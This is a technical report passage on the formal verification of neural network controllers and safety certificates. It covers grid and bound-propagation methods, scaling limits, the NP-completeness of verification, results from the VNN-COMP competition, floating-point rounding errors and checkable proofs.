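These figures measure distance by the variable that changes most. If L refers to straight-line distance instead, the cells have to be smaller, because a cell's corners are farther from its centre than its sides are. With six variables, each axis then needs 123 cells, or about 3.5 trillion in total.

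Gao and colleagues use the same idea to prove that an algorithm can always answer their weakened question. They lay a grid over the domain, fine enough that no function in the formula changes by δ/4 or more between a state and the nearest grid point, and evaluate the formula at the grid points. Checking a certificate this way would be slow.

A single Lipschitz constant L for the whole region is wasteful because it must hold even where the function is steepest. For a Lyapunov function V, the relevant quantity is V̇, whose slope depends on the curvature of V and on how quickly the equations of motion vary. The margin by which V̇ is negative also differs between cells. It shrinks to zero near the equilibrium, where the cells would have to become arbitrarily small, so this method must also leave out a ball around that point. Elsewhere, it helps to compute a separate bound for each cell and to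 use small cells only where the margin is thin.

### Bound propagation and dReal on the same networks

Vertovec and colleagues do this for barrier functions. They divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and compute linear upper and lower bounds on B in each one by passing bounds through the network layer by layer.

The condition on ∇B is harder to bound. The gradient of a network is a product of terms from all its layers, and the condition multiplies it by f(x). The method replaces each product of two uncertain quantities with a linear bound. For example, if a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 5, then (a − 1)(b − 3) cannot be negative, so ab is at least 3a + b − 3. This bound is too low by at most 2. Halving the width of both ranges reduces the largest error to 0.5, so splitting a region makes the bounds much tighter.

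The method uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, with a proven limit on its error. In each region, the final bounds either prove the condition, prove that it fails somewhere, or leave the question open. If the question is open, the program splits the region along its longest edge and checks both parts. A graphics processor can check many regions at once. In the tests, the smallest regions were where B or the left side of its inequality was close to zero.

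Vertovec and colleagues ran their own program and dReal on the same tanh networks for six systems, four with two state variables, one with three and one with four. Their program certified the entire state space for all six. The number of regions includes those that the program later split.

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Time with linear bounds (s) | Regions | Time with dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
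| 64, 64 | 1.66 | 1,432 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 | 4,608 | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 | 3,026,098 | no result given |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two networks that dReal could certify. Some of this speedup comes from the graphics processor, though it was a modest one with 6 GB of memory in an ordinary desktop computer. Both methods divide the state space. dReal keeps a box of possible values for the variables, removes parts that cannot satisfy the formula, and splits the box when it can remove no more. The methods differ mainly in how tightly they bound the network in a region and how much computation that takes.

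The network with 512 neurons took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with roughly 1 millisecond for those with two layers of 64. But the slowest check was on one of the smaller networks, because it needed 3 million regions. Linear bounds made much larger certificates practical, but the total time still depended on the number of regions. The barrier functions were the only neural networks in these tests. Four of the systems had no control input, and for the other two, the check shows only that a suitable input exists.

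### Systems with random disturbances

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train certificates for systems under continuous random noise, such as an aircraft in turbulence. Because the noise usually rules out a guarantee of reaching the goal, the certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the system gets there without first entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a function V that must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 at every starting state and at least β at every unsafe one. Everywhere else outside the goal, its expected rate of change must be negative.

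The average value of V then cannot rise above 1. If the system entered the unsafe region with probability p, that average would be at least pβ, so p can be at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 95%.

The expected rate of change also depends on the curvature of V. If V = x², for example, random pushes of +h and −h cancel out in x but raise V by h² on average. The network must therefore be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLUs.

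Kong and colleagues explain why earlier methods were limited to low-dimensional systems. SMT solvers slow down as the number of state variables grows, and spurious counterexamples from dReal add rounds of training. Methods that divide the state space into cells avoid the solver, but the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Kong and colleagues also describe extending one recent SMT method to systems with continuous random noise as an open problem.

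Their own method combines training and verification. It computes bounds on V and on its expected rate of change in every cell, sums the worst possible violations, and trains the network to reduce this sum. When the sum reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate check is necessary. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

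They tested it on geometric Brownian motion, in which the size of the random changes depends on the state. Its basic structure stays the same for any number of variables. All the certificates below guarantee a probability of 95%.

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method that also divides the state space used 92,911 cells for two variables and ran out of memory with three. Using cells of different sizes helps, since each extra variable multiplied their number by 6 to 12, compared with 50 for the uniform grid in the margin calculation. But going from four to five variables still made the method with varied cells 27 times slower, and Kong and colleagues put its practical limit at around five.

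The same method can train a neural network controller together with its certificate. For a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight, this took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells. The resulting certificate guarantees a safe transition with a probability of at least 95% if the noise and the aircraft behave as modelled. Unlike most of the earlier certificates, it applies to the controller network itself.

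### Certificates from random samples

For systems with more variables, Kong and colleagues no longer check every state. They train the network in the ordinary way, then freeze every layer except the last. V is linear in the weights of that layer, so each condition at a given state is a linear inequality in those weights. They then draw N random states and use linear programming to find weights that satisfy the conditions at all of them, with β as large as possible.

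The guarantee concerns the share v of the state space where the conditions may still fail, measured by the probability of drawing such a state. If the last layer has d adjustable numbers and q is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, it is enough to draw

N ≥ 2(ln(1/q) + d)/v

states. With q = 10⁻⁹ and d = 44, 100,000 samples limit v to about 0.13%. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. For a system with ten variables, the calculation took 9.5 seconds with 100,000 samples and 94 seconds with a million, which reduced v to 0.013%. Adjusting the last layer was essential. When Kong and colleagues kept the weights from the ordinary training, at least one sample violated a condition in every test.

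This is stronger than finding no violation in a test, because the program bounds what the sample may have missed. It can also be used on systems whose state space is impractical to cover with cells. For a system with ten variables, the certificate gives a probability above 99.99% of reaching the goal safely.

But that probability holds only if the conditions are also true in the part of the state space that the guarantee leaves out, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. That part can be wide despite its small volume. In ten dimensions, a cube that spans half the range of every variable takes up only 0.1% of the space, less than the 0.13% that the guarantee leaves out with 100,000 samples. The formula also doesn't limit how often the system visits the violating states, because v depends on how the samples are drawn, not on where the controller steers. The states left out could also be the most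 important ones, since even in the APL game the critical cubes made up only 0.8% of the grid.

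## What limits the size of a check: state variables, neurons and exact arithmetic

Kong and colleagues divided cells only where they had to, but each extra state variable still multiplied the number of cells by 6 to 12. The number grows much faster when all cells are the same size. APL's grid of 23.2 million cubes has about 285 cubes along each of its three axes, so each further variable would multiply the number of cells by 285. The ACAS Xu networks take five continuous inputs, so a grid at the same resolution would have about 1.9 trillion cells.

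The time for such a check depends on the solver. APL did not publish its running times, but other studies did. Marabou took a median of 3 seconds per box in the ACAS sXu study, and ReluVal took about 0.4 milliseconds per query on Julian's small VerticalCAS networks.

| State variables | Cells | One machine, 3 s per cell | One machine, 0.4 ms per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 million | 2.2 years | 2.6 hours |
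| 4 | 6.6 billion | 630 years | 1 month |
| 5 | 1.9 trillion | 180,000 years | 24 years |
| 6 | 540 trillion | 51 million years | 6,800 years |

Each cell can be checked independently, so a thousand processors running the faster tool could check the five-variable grid in about nine days, but adding a sixth variable would increase that to almost seven years.

Checking only the critical states reduces the work by a constant factor. If their share were still 0.8% in five dimensions, 15 billion cells would remain, which would take 1,400 years at 3 seconds each. Using small cells only along the borders between advisories can save more. A border in a five-dimensional space has four dimensions, so covering it takes roughly 285⁴ small cells, about as many as a full grid over four variables. Adding a sixth variable would still multiply that number by 285.

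The resolution also depends on the network. If one network meets its condition by half the margin of another, its cells may have to be half as wide, as in the Lipschitz calculation for certificates. In five dimensions, that means 32 times as many cells.

Researchers have mostly dealt with these limits by removing variables. APL's grid uses the relative altitude of the two aircraft instead of two separate altitudes, which loses nothing. Julian fixed both speeds in the HorizontalCAS study, which removed two variables but restricted the proof to that pair of speeds.

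### Why a single query can be hard

More neurons make each query harder, even if the number of cells stays the same. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding queries about ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves these problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

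The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula joins n clauses with "and", and each clause joins three statements or their negations with "or", as in "A or B or not C". The task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. The proof turns the formula into a network with one input per statement, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If x is the input for C, then 1 − x represents "not C". For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

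y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If at least one of the three values is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. The network adds up the y values of all clauses, and the query is whether the sum can equal n, which requires every clause to be true.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, so a clause whose three values are all 1/3 also gives y = 1, although no statement is true. The query must therefore also force each input to be 0 or 1. It can do this by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each input x. This expression equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The expression in the original proof does not work, because it also allows x = 0.5. With the corrected condition, a method that answered every query about ReLU networks quickly would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

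Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because one can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, objected that a counterexample consists of real numbers, which may have endless digits, so the argument needs a limit on their length. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves such a limit and extends the result to all piecewise linear activations. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single layer and simple requirements, so making networks shallower does not remove the worst case.

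VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses this construction as a test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know in advance which ones.

These hard cases have many inputs, because every statement in the formula becomes an input of the network. A controller usually has only a few. In a network with five inputs and a single layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a flat surface in the input space. These surfaces cut the space into at most about 20 billion pieces, compared with 2 × 10^90 combinations if every ReLU could switch independently. The ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50 ReLUs, and the same reasoning limits them to about 2 × 10^38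 pieces. This is still far too many to list, but for a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a verifier designed to run partly on special-purpose optical or quantum hardware. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the number of rounds the verifier needs is polynomial in the size of the network, but with five inputs and two layers the exponent in the formula is 16. The number of inputs therefore affects both how many cells a grid needs and how complicated the network can be inside one of them.

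### Few large cells or many small ones

The total time is the number of cells multiplied by the average time per cell. Using smaller cells increases their number but reduces the time each one takes, because fewer ReLUs can switch inside it. In a very small cell, an SMT solver has little left to search and spends most of its time setting up and solving linear programs that are hardly necessary. Tools that only compute bounds avoid this work.

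For example, plain intervals gave a lower bound of 1.3 for the braking network's output on the cell [0.6, 1.3], but the condition requires 1.67. Suppose the tool splits the cell at x = 1 and keeps the same requirement for both parts. The bound is 1.7 on [1, 1.3], which is enough, but 1.6 on [0.6, 1], which is slightly too low. Splitting [0.6, 1] at 0.8 raises the bound to 1.8 on both parts. The condition is then proved on the whole cell with five interval calculations of a few additions each, instead of the SMT solver's case split.

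The method works because the error of interval bounds shrinks as the cell gets smaller. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results to get 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and returns a range from −4 to 4. If the cell is half as wide, the error is half as large.

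But the error can grow quickly from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more precise bounds with intervals in parts of two digit recognisers. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in the four-layer network and by up to 792 in the six-layer one. Intervals therefore suit small cells and shallow networks, such as the VerticalCAS networks that Julian used ReluVal on, which have five layers of 25 ReLUs.

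Dividing the input space is also practical only when there are few inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and cutting the range of each in half would produce 2^3072 boxes. For image networks, verifiers usually split individual ReLUs into their active and inactive cases instead. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does both at the same time.

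### From Marabou to branch and bound on graphics processors

According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair may break another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the second version of Marabou instead works with the total violation of all ReLUs. If a ReLU has input u and output r, its violation is r − max(0, u), provided the linear constraints already ensure that r is at least 0 and at least u. For example, u = 0.2 and r = 0.5 give a violation of 0.3. The solver tries to reduce the sum of these violations, and if the sum reaches zero, it has found a genuine counterexample. The sum shows whether a change helps overall, while checking only the ReLU just repaired does not.

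Researchers used Marabou for the ACAS sXu networks and the flight-tested controller, but it did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN, mainly developed at the University of Illinois, has won the competition every year since 2021. It uses branch and bound, computing bounds on the network's output and splitting the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose to decide it.

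The bounds come from a method called CROWN, which places one straight line above and one below the graph of each ReLU that can be either active or inactive on the cell. It then works backwards from the output to express the final bound as a linear function of the network's inputs. For the braking network on [0.6, 1.3], this gives b ≥ 2.257 − 0.429x, which is never below 1.7 on the cell. Unlike interval bounds, this bound accounts for both neurons depending on the same x.

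The "alpha" in the name refers to the lower lines. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph of a ReLU, and the slope that gives the best final bound depends on the rest of the network. So the program adjusts each slope by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

The "beta" refers to a parameter β that lets the program use the branch conditions when it computes bounds. Suppose the program needs a lower bound on a function f in the branch where the input u of some ReLU is at least 0. For any β ≥ 0, f − βu is at most f in this branch, so a lower bound on f − βu is also a lower bound on f. The program can choose the β that gives the highest bound. For example, suppose f = u, with u between −1 and 1. Ignoring the branch condition gives a lower bound of −1. With β = 1, f − βu is zero everywhere, so the bound rises to 0, which is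 the minimum of f in this branch.

Earlier tools solved a linear program in each branch to take such conditions into account. With β, alpha-beta-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of branches at once. Because each branch takes so little time, the tool can create many of them.

Memory then becomes the limit. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors in two ways. One nearly halved the peak memory but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. The other saved 34% to 39% and gave the same bounds as a single processor. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

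SMT methods are still used in the competition. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Like Z3, it uses DPLL(T) to search for combinations of ReLU cases, but it detects contradictions using bounds on the network.

### Large networks in small regions

The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 3,618 queries on 553 networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI programming assistant, came second. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool with many errors could hardly have placed that high.

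The organisers limit the time for each set of queries, usually to six hours in total. The ten ACAS Xu requirements now make up 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, the queries that Reluplex answered took about ten days in total.

The networks in the competition differ greatly in size, but the regions in which the tools check them differ just as much. The time limits in the table are averages for 2026.

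| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Region covered by one query | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one and all pixel values of a photograph | 20 min |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 100 s |
| Aircraft taxiing from camera images | 203,000 | 4 | The part of the input space covered by one linear approximation | 15 min |
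| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten hand-written regions | 116 s |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole state space | about 90 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 10 min |

The first two rows concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the class the network assigns to it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers can prove such properties for networks with more than a million neurons. But each proof covers only small changes to one photograph, and nobody can list all the photographs a camera might take.

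The check of the taxiing network is closer to the method in this report. A controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs. The developers had already approximated the controller with a linear function on each part of the input space. Each query checks whether the network stays within a fixed distance of the linear function on one part. This makes a combined network with 203,000 parameters checkable, but the proof applies only to images that the second network can generate.

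In the cersyve queries, one region covers the whole state space. Kaulen and colleagues point out that most other test sets cover only small regions or part of the state space. Each cersyve file combines a certificate with the controller and the equations of motion, so verifiers can treat all three as one network. These networks have up to six state variables but only a few thousand parameters.

The lattice networks are much simpler than their parameter counts suggest, so they only seem to contradict this pattern. Some have 67 million parameters, and the query covers their whole input range. But each network has only two inputs and combines at most 64 linear functions, written out as an ordinary ReLU network in which many weights are zero. The requirement only compares the network's single output with a random number.

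For controllers, a better reference point is *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, which checks VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs over a full range of altitudes, speeds and times for level intruders. In 2025, Vertovec and colleagues certified a network with 512 tanh neurons over its whole state space, but that network was a barrier function, not a controller. A whole-range proof for a controller with even 10,000 neurons would be a large step beyond these results, although verifiers can handle much bigger networks when they check only inputs close to a single image.

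The competition's file format has also limited whole-range checks. Until recently, it allowed only linear conditions, so test designers had to build the laws of motion into the network. One team trained a small ReLU network to imitate a drone's motion, then had verifiers try to prove that the controller stabilises this imitation. Such a proof applies to the real equations only if someone also bounds the imitation's error. The 2026 format allows nonlinear conditions, and the competition included 50 nonlinear queries about adaptive cruise control, outside the main ranking.

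Some researchers hope to extend these methods to language models, and Manino and colleagues describe such work as well under way. The competition's nearest example is a set of 1,080 queries about short texts, such as questions to a chatbot about whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs sorts the sentences into two classes. Verifiers check only the small network, in boxes around rewordings of sentences from a dataset, and the check doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the boxes. The query set's designers suggest using such networks as filters for larger systems. The competition also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but the two that classify images have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another test set contains image-generation networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters,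 some of which include vision transformers, but these networks have only five inputs, and each query restricts the inputs to small ranges. An exhaustive check of a language model would also need a written safety condition, and open-ended text has no accepted condition comparable to a cylinder with a radius of 500 ft.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

A solver checks a network in exact arithmetic, but the controller runs on a computer that rounds. On the cell [2.5, 2.6], the condition requires braking of at least 0.4, and the network's least braking is exactly 0.4, at x = 2.6. A computer with 64-bit floating-point numbers cannot store 2.6 exactly. It stores a number about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ larger and calculates a braking of 0.39999999999999991, which violates the condition that the solver proved.

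The error is harmless here because the true requirement at x = 2.6 is only about 0.385. A conservative condition can absorb small errors, but nobody should rely on it without knowing how large the errors can be. An engineer could instead require slightly more braking than necessary, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. That error is hard to bound for large networks because it depends on the number format and the order in which the computer adds. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), so two programs that run the same network may return different outputs.

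Manino and colleagues show that rounding can even change the shape of a function. The activation function SoftSign, defined as x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for an x that is larger by 0.00000286. Adding 1 in the denominator takes it above 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer therefore has to round the denominator, in this case up, while the numerator needs no rounding, so the quotient is too small. According to Manino and colleagues, such differences in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that network verifiers produce.

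One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general tools for checking C programs on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3% and no answer in the rest, so roughly one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them the source code of mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped.

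For some of the test programs, Manino and colleagues established the correct answer by trying every possible input. This is feasible for a function of one variable because there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers. At a million tests per second, trying them all takes 72 minutes, but trying every pair of values for a function of two variables would take about 585,000 years. Rounding makes the state space finite, but the number of inputs to test still grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of cells in a grid does.

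Bak and Tran's approach to ACAS Xu avoids part of the problem, because the check runs the network on one rounded input per cell. If the check uses the same hardware and software as the aircraft, it includes every rounding error in the network's calculation. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert instead allowed for bounded errors in the envelope.

Rounding also causes disagreements between verifiers. At the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated the requirement on one computer but not on another, so they scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. Under the second rule, 18 of CORA's *unsat* answers changed from correct to incorrect, because in each case another tool had found a state that almost violated the requirement.

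Ladner and colleagues point out that such a tolerance changes the question. A requirement may hold exactly but fail once it is relaxed by a millionth, so two tools can defensibly give opposite answers. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn an *unsat* answer only if, when run in a fixed version of the software, it meets the input conditions and violates the requirement without any tolerance. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points but does not affect other tools. These rules make the scoring reproducible, but the fixed software also rounds, so it cannot settle the closest cases.

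### Answers that a second program can check

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Anyone can check a *sat* answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an *unsat* answer usually comes with nothing to check. The competition therefore includes queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A tool that answers *unsat* to one of these almost certainly has a bug, but passing these tests does not prove that a tool's other answers are right.

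A verifier could instead write down its reasoning for another program to check. For the braking network, suppose the query is whether any state in [0.6, 1.3] has b < 5/3. The record needs only two cases. If x is at most 1, then b = 2, and if x is at least 1, then b is at least 1.7, so both cases contradict b < 5/3.

The second program only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the inequalities in each case contradict each other. It can do this with exact fractions and can be short enough for people to inspect. The verifier can find the proof by any method, including floating-point arithmetic on a graphics processor.

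Larger networks may need very many cases, and the proof grows with them. Kaulen and colleagues say that requiring proofs for *unsat* answers is a longer-term goal of the competition, and refer to a growing body of research on producing them. Such a proof usually assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed controller must be handled separately. For a controller checked cell by cell, a complete record would contain one proof per cell, a proof that the cells leave no gaps, and a proof that the conditions together imply safety. Theorem provers such as KeYmaera X can already check the last proof.
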